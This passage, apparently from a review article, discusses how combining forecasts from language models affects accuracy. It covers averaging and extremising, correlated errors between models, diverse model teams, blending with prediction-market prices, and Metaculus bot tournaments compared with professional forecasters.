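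A language model that weighed all ten forecasts did worse than the simple average because it gave too much importance to outlying opinions. The system beat the average only when the supervising model looked for the causes of disagreement and searched for the missing facts. Even then, the supervising model's revision replaced the average only if that model was highly confident in it. The improvement came from both new information and a different way of combining the forecasts.

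Extremising helped more than averaging did. Alur and colleagues explain this by suggesting that language models hedge, probably because of training on human ratings, and so may answer 60% when the evidence supports 85%. Pooling can account for little of this underconfidence. If the averaged forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, a spread of 0.0042 would raise the regression slope only from 1 to about 1.07, so most of the hedging must already be present in the single answers.

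The correction may work less well elsewhere. Alur and colleagues took √3 from earlier work, so they did not fit it to the test questions. When they estimated the correction on a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, and the gain over the simple average was a little over half as large as with √3. A model with less hedged forecasts would need a smaller d.

Combining repeated answers also improved accuracy in other tests. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), the median of five answers was generally more accurate than one answer on 965 questions, and using the median changed the ranking of some models. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 lowered the Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142.

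Averaging ten runs also made GPT-5.1's answers more consistent with each other. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should sum to 100%, and averaging cut the squared violation by 76%. If the violations were entirely random and independent between runs, it would have fallen by 90%, so about 15% of the original squared violation was the same in every run. When exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities should also sum to 100%, but the squared violation fell by only 21%. By the same calculation, about three-quarters of it was systematic, and more runs would not remove that part.

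### How similar different models' errors are

Models from different companies are trained separately, but on much of the same text. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models behave like a single forecaster with noise, and that using all of them is only marginally better than using one.

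A correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors does not show that the models forecast in similar ways. Each error is the probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. In the earlier example, two calibrated people with independent evidence have an error correlation of 0.84. Even two people who give unrelated random probabilities would have highly correlated errors. The correlation does limit how much a simple average can reduce the error, because averaging does not remove the part that comes from the outcome being unpredictable.

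The three models in Spiro's study had Brier scores of 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. Together with the models' biases and correlations, these scores imply that a simple average would have scored about 0.150, 7% better than the best model. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging could not remove that shared bias. The Metaculus community's forecast scored 0.084. Some of the events happened before the models' training ended, so the models' scores may be misleadingly good, but the correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models probably knew.

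Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of the shared outcome, because researchers can check whether two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models do this more often if they have the same developer or basic design, and if both are accurate. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. These questions test knowledge, though, and forecasts of uncertain events also contain errors that no model could avoid.

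### When mixing models helps

A 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that the combined forecasts of 12 language models matched the accuracy of a tournament of about 900 people. It did not settle whether combining forecasts from several models is better than combining several forecasts from one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They used four general models and one fine-tuned for forecasting, and scored every way of dividing five forecasts among them, with at most three from each.

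The best team had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Without Grok 4, the best team from the remaining models scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini instead lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but the other general models made similar forecasts to one another, and Grok 4's differed more from theirs.

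These effects are small. A gain of 1.7 points is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 60.7% instead of 60%. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, chose the best of 101 teams using the same questions they scored it on, and they gave no margins of error. The limit of three forecasts per model also ruled out single-model teams. Their result supports trying a less similar model, but a forecaster would need to test Grok 4 on new questions to confirm that it was the right one.

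In other tests, combining models had little or no advantage over using the best one. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the average of four models had a Brier score of 0.219 and the median 0.215, against 0.217 for the best of the four. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that when language models ranked new business ventures by their prospects, every combination, including one of only the top three models, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. As with economic forecasts, these comparisons favour the best model because it is chosen in hindsight.

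Averaging also cannot turn a group of poor forecasters into a good one. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the simple average of 15 models scored 0.313, clearly worse than always answering 50%. Averaging the log odds, which usually gives more extreme forecasts than averaging the probabilities, did even worse. A regression trained to combine the models scored 0.241, barely better than always answering 50%.

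*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) reports that which models are in a group can matter more than how many there are, but that picking the most dissimilar models did not consistently improve predictions. This agrees with the earlier results on diversity.

One can also add a prediction-market price to the average. On Alur and colleagues' market questions, their system scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111, but a combination with a third of the weight on the system did better than either, scoring 0.106. In *ForecastGym*, the market scored 0.176, and adding the models' average made the score worse, even with only 20% of the weight on the models.

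Error correlations explain the difference. Under the two-forecast formula, the less accurate forecast gets a positive weight only if the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is below the ratio of the better forecast's typical error to the worse one's. In *ForecastGym*, that ratio was 0.90 and the published scores imply a correlation of about 0.92, so the models get no positive weight. For Alur and colleagues' system, the ratio was 0.94 and the implied correlation was about 0.8, which is low enough for a positive weight.

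The weights must still be estimated. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 and the market scored 0.097. Alur and colleagues used a regression to combine the two, which gave the AIA Forecaster 87% of the weight. On questions left out of the fitting, the combination scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AIA Forecaster alone.

### Bots against professional forecasters

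Metaculus also runs tournaments for automated forecasters, or bots, most of them built on language models. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 and the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, where zero is a tie with the professionals.

For each question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. If the professionals gave the outcome 60%, a score of −0.26 means the bots gave it 59.8%, and a score of −12.08 means they gave it 53.2%. The gap between the top ten and the professionals was far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03.

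In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus took the median of the team's probabilities for yes-or-no questions. For multiple-choice questions it rescaled the medians to sum to 100%, and for numerical questions it used a linear pool of the bots' distributions. It chose the team's ten bots by their total scores on questions that the professionals did not answer. This made the comparison fair, because luck on the test questions could not help a bot qualify. The summer tournament presumably followed the same rules.

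The median protects against a few absurd forecasts, but not against many mediocre ones. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and all beat the top bot alone. Larger teams did steadily worse until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. Many of the added bots probably shared errors as well as being less accurate, because more than 60 of the 173 bots that season were Metaculus's own, which ran the same instructions on different language models.
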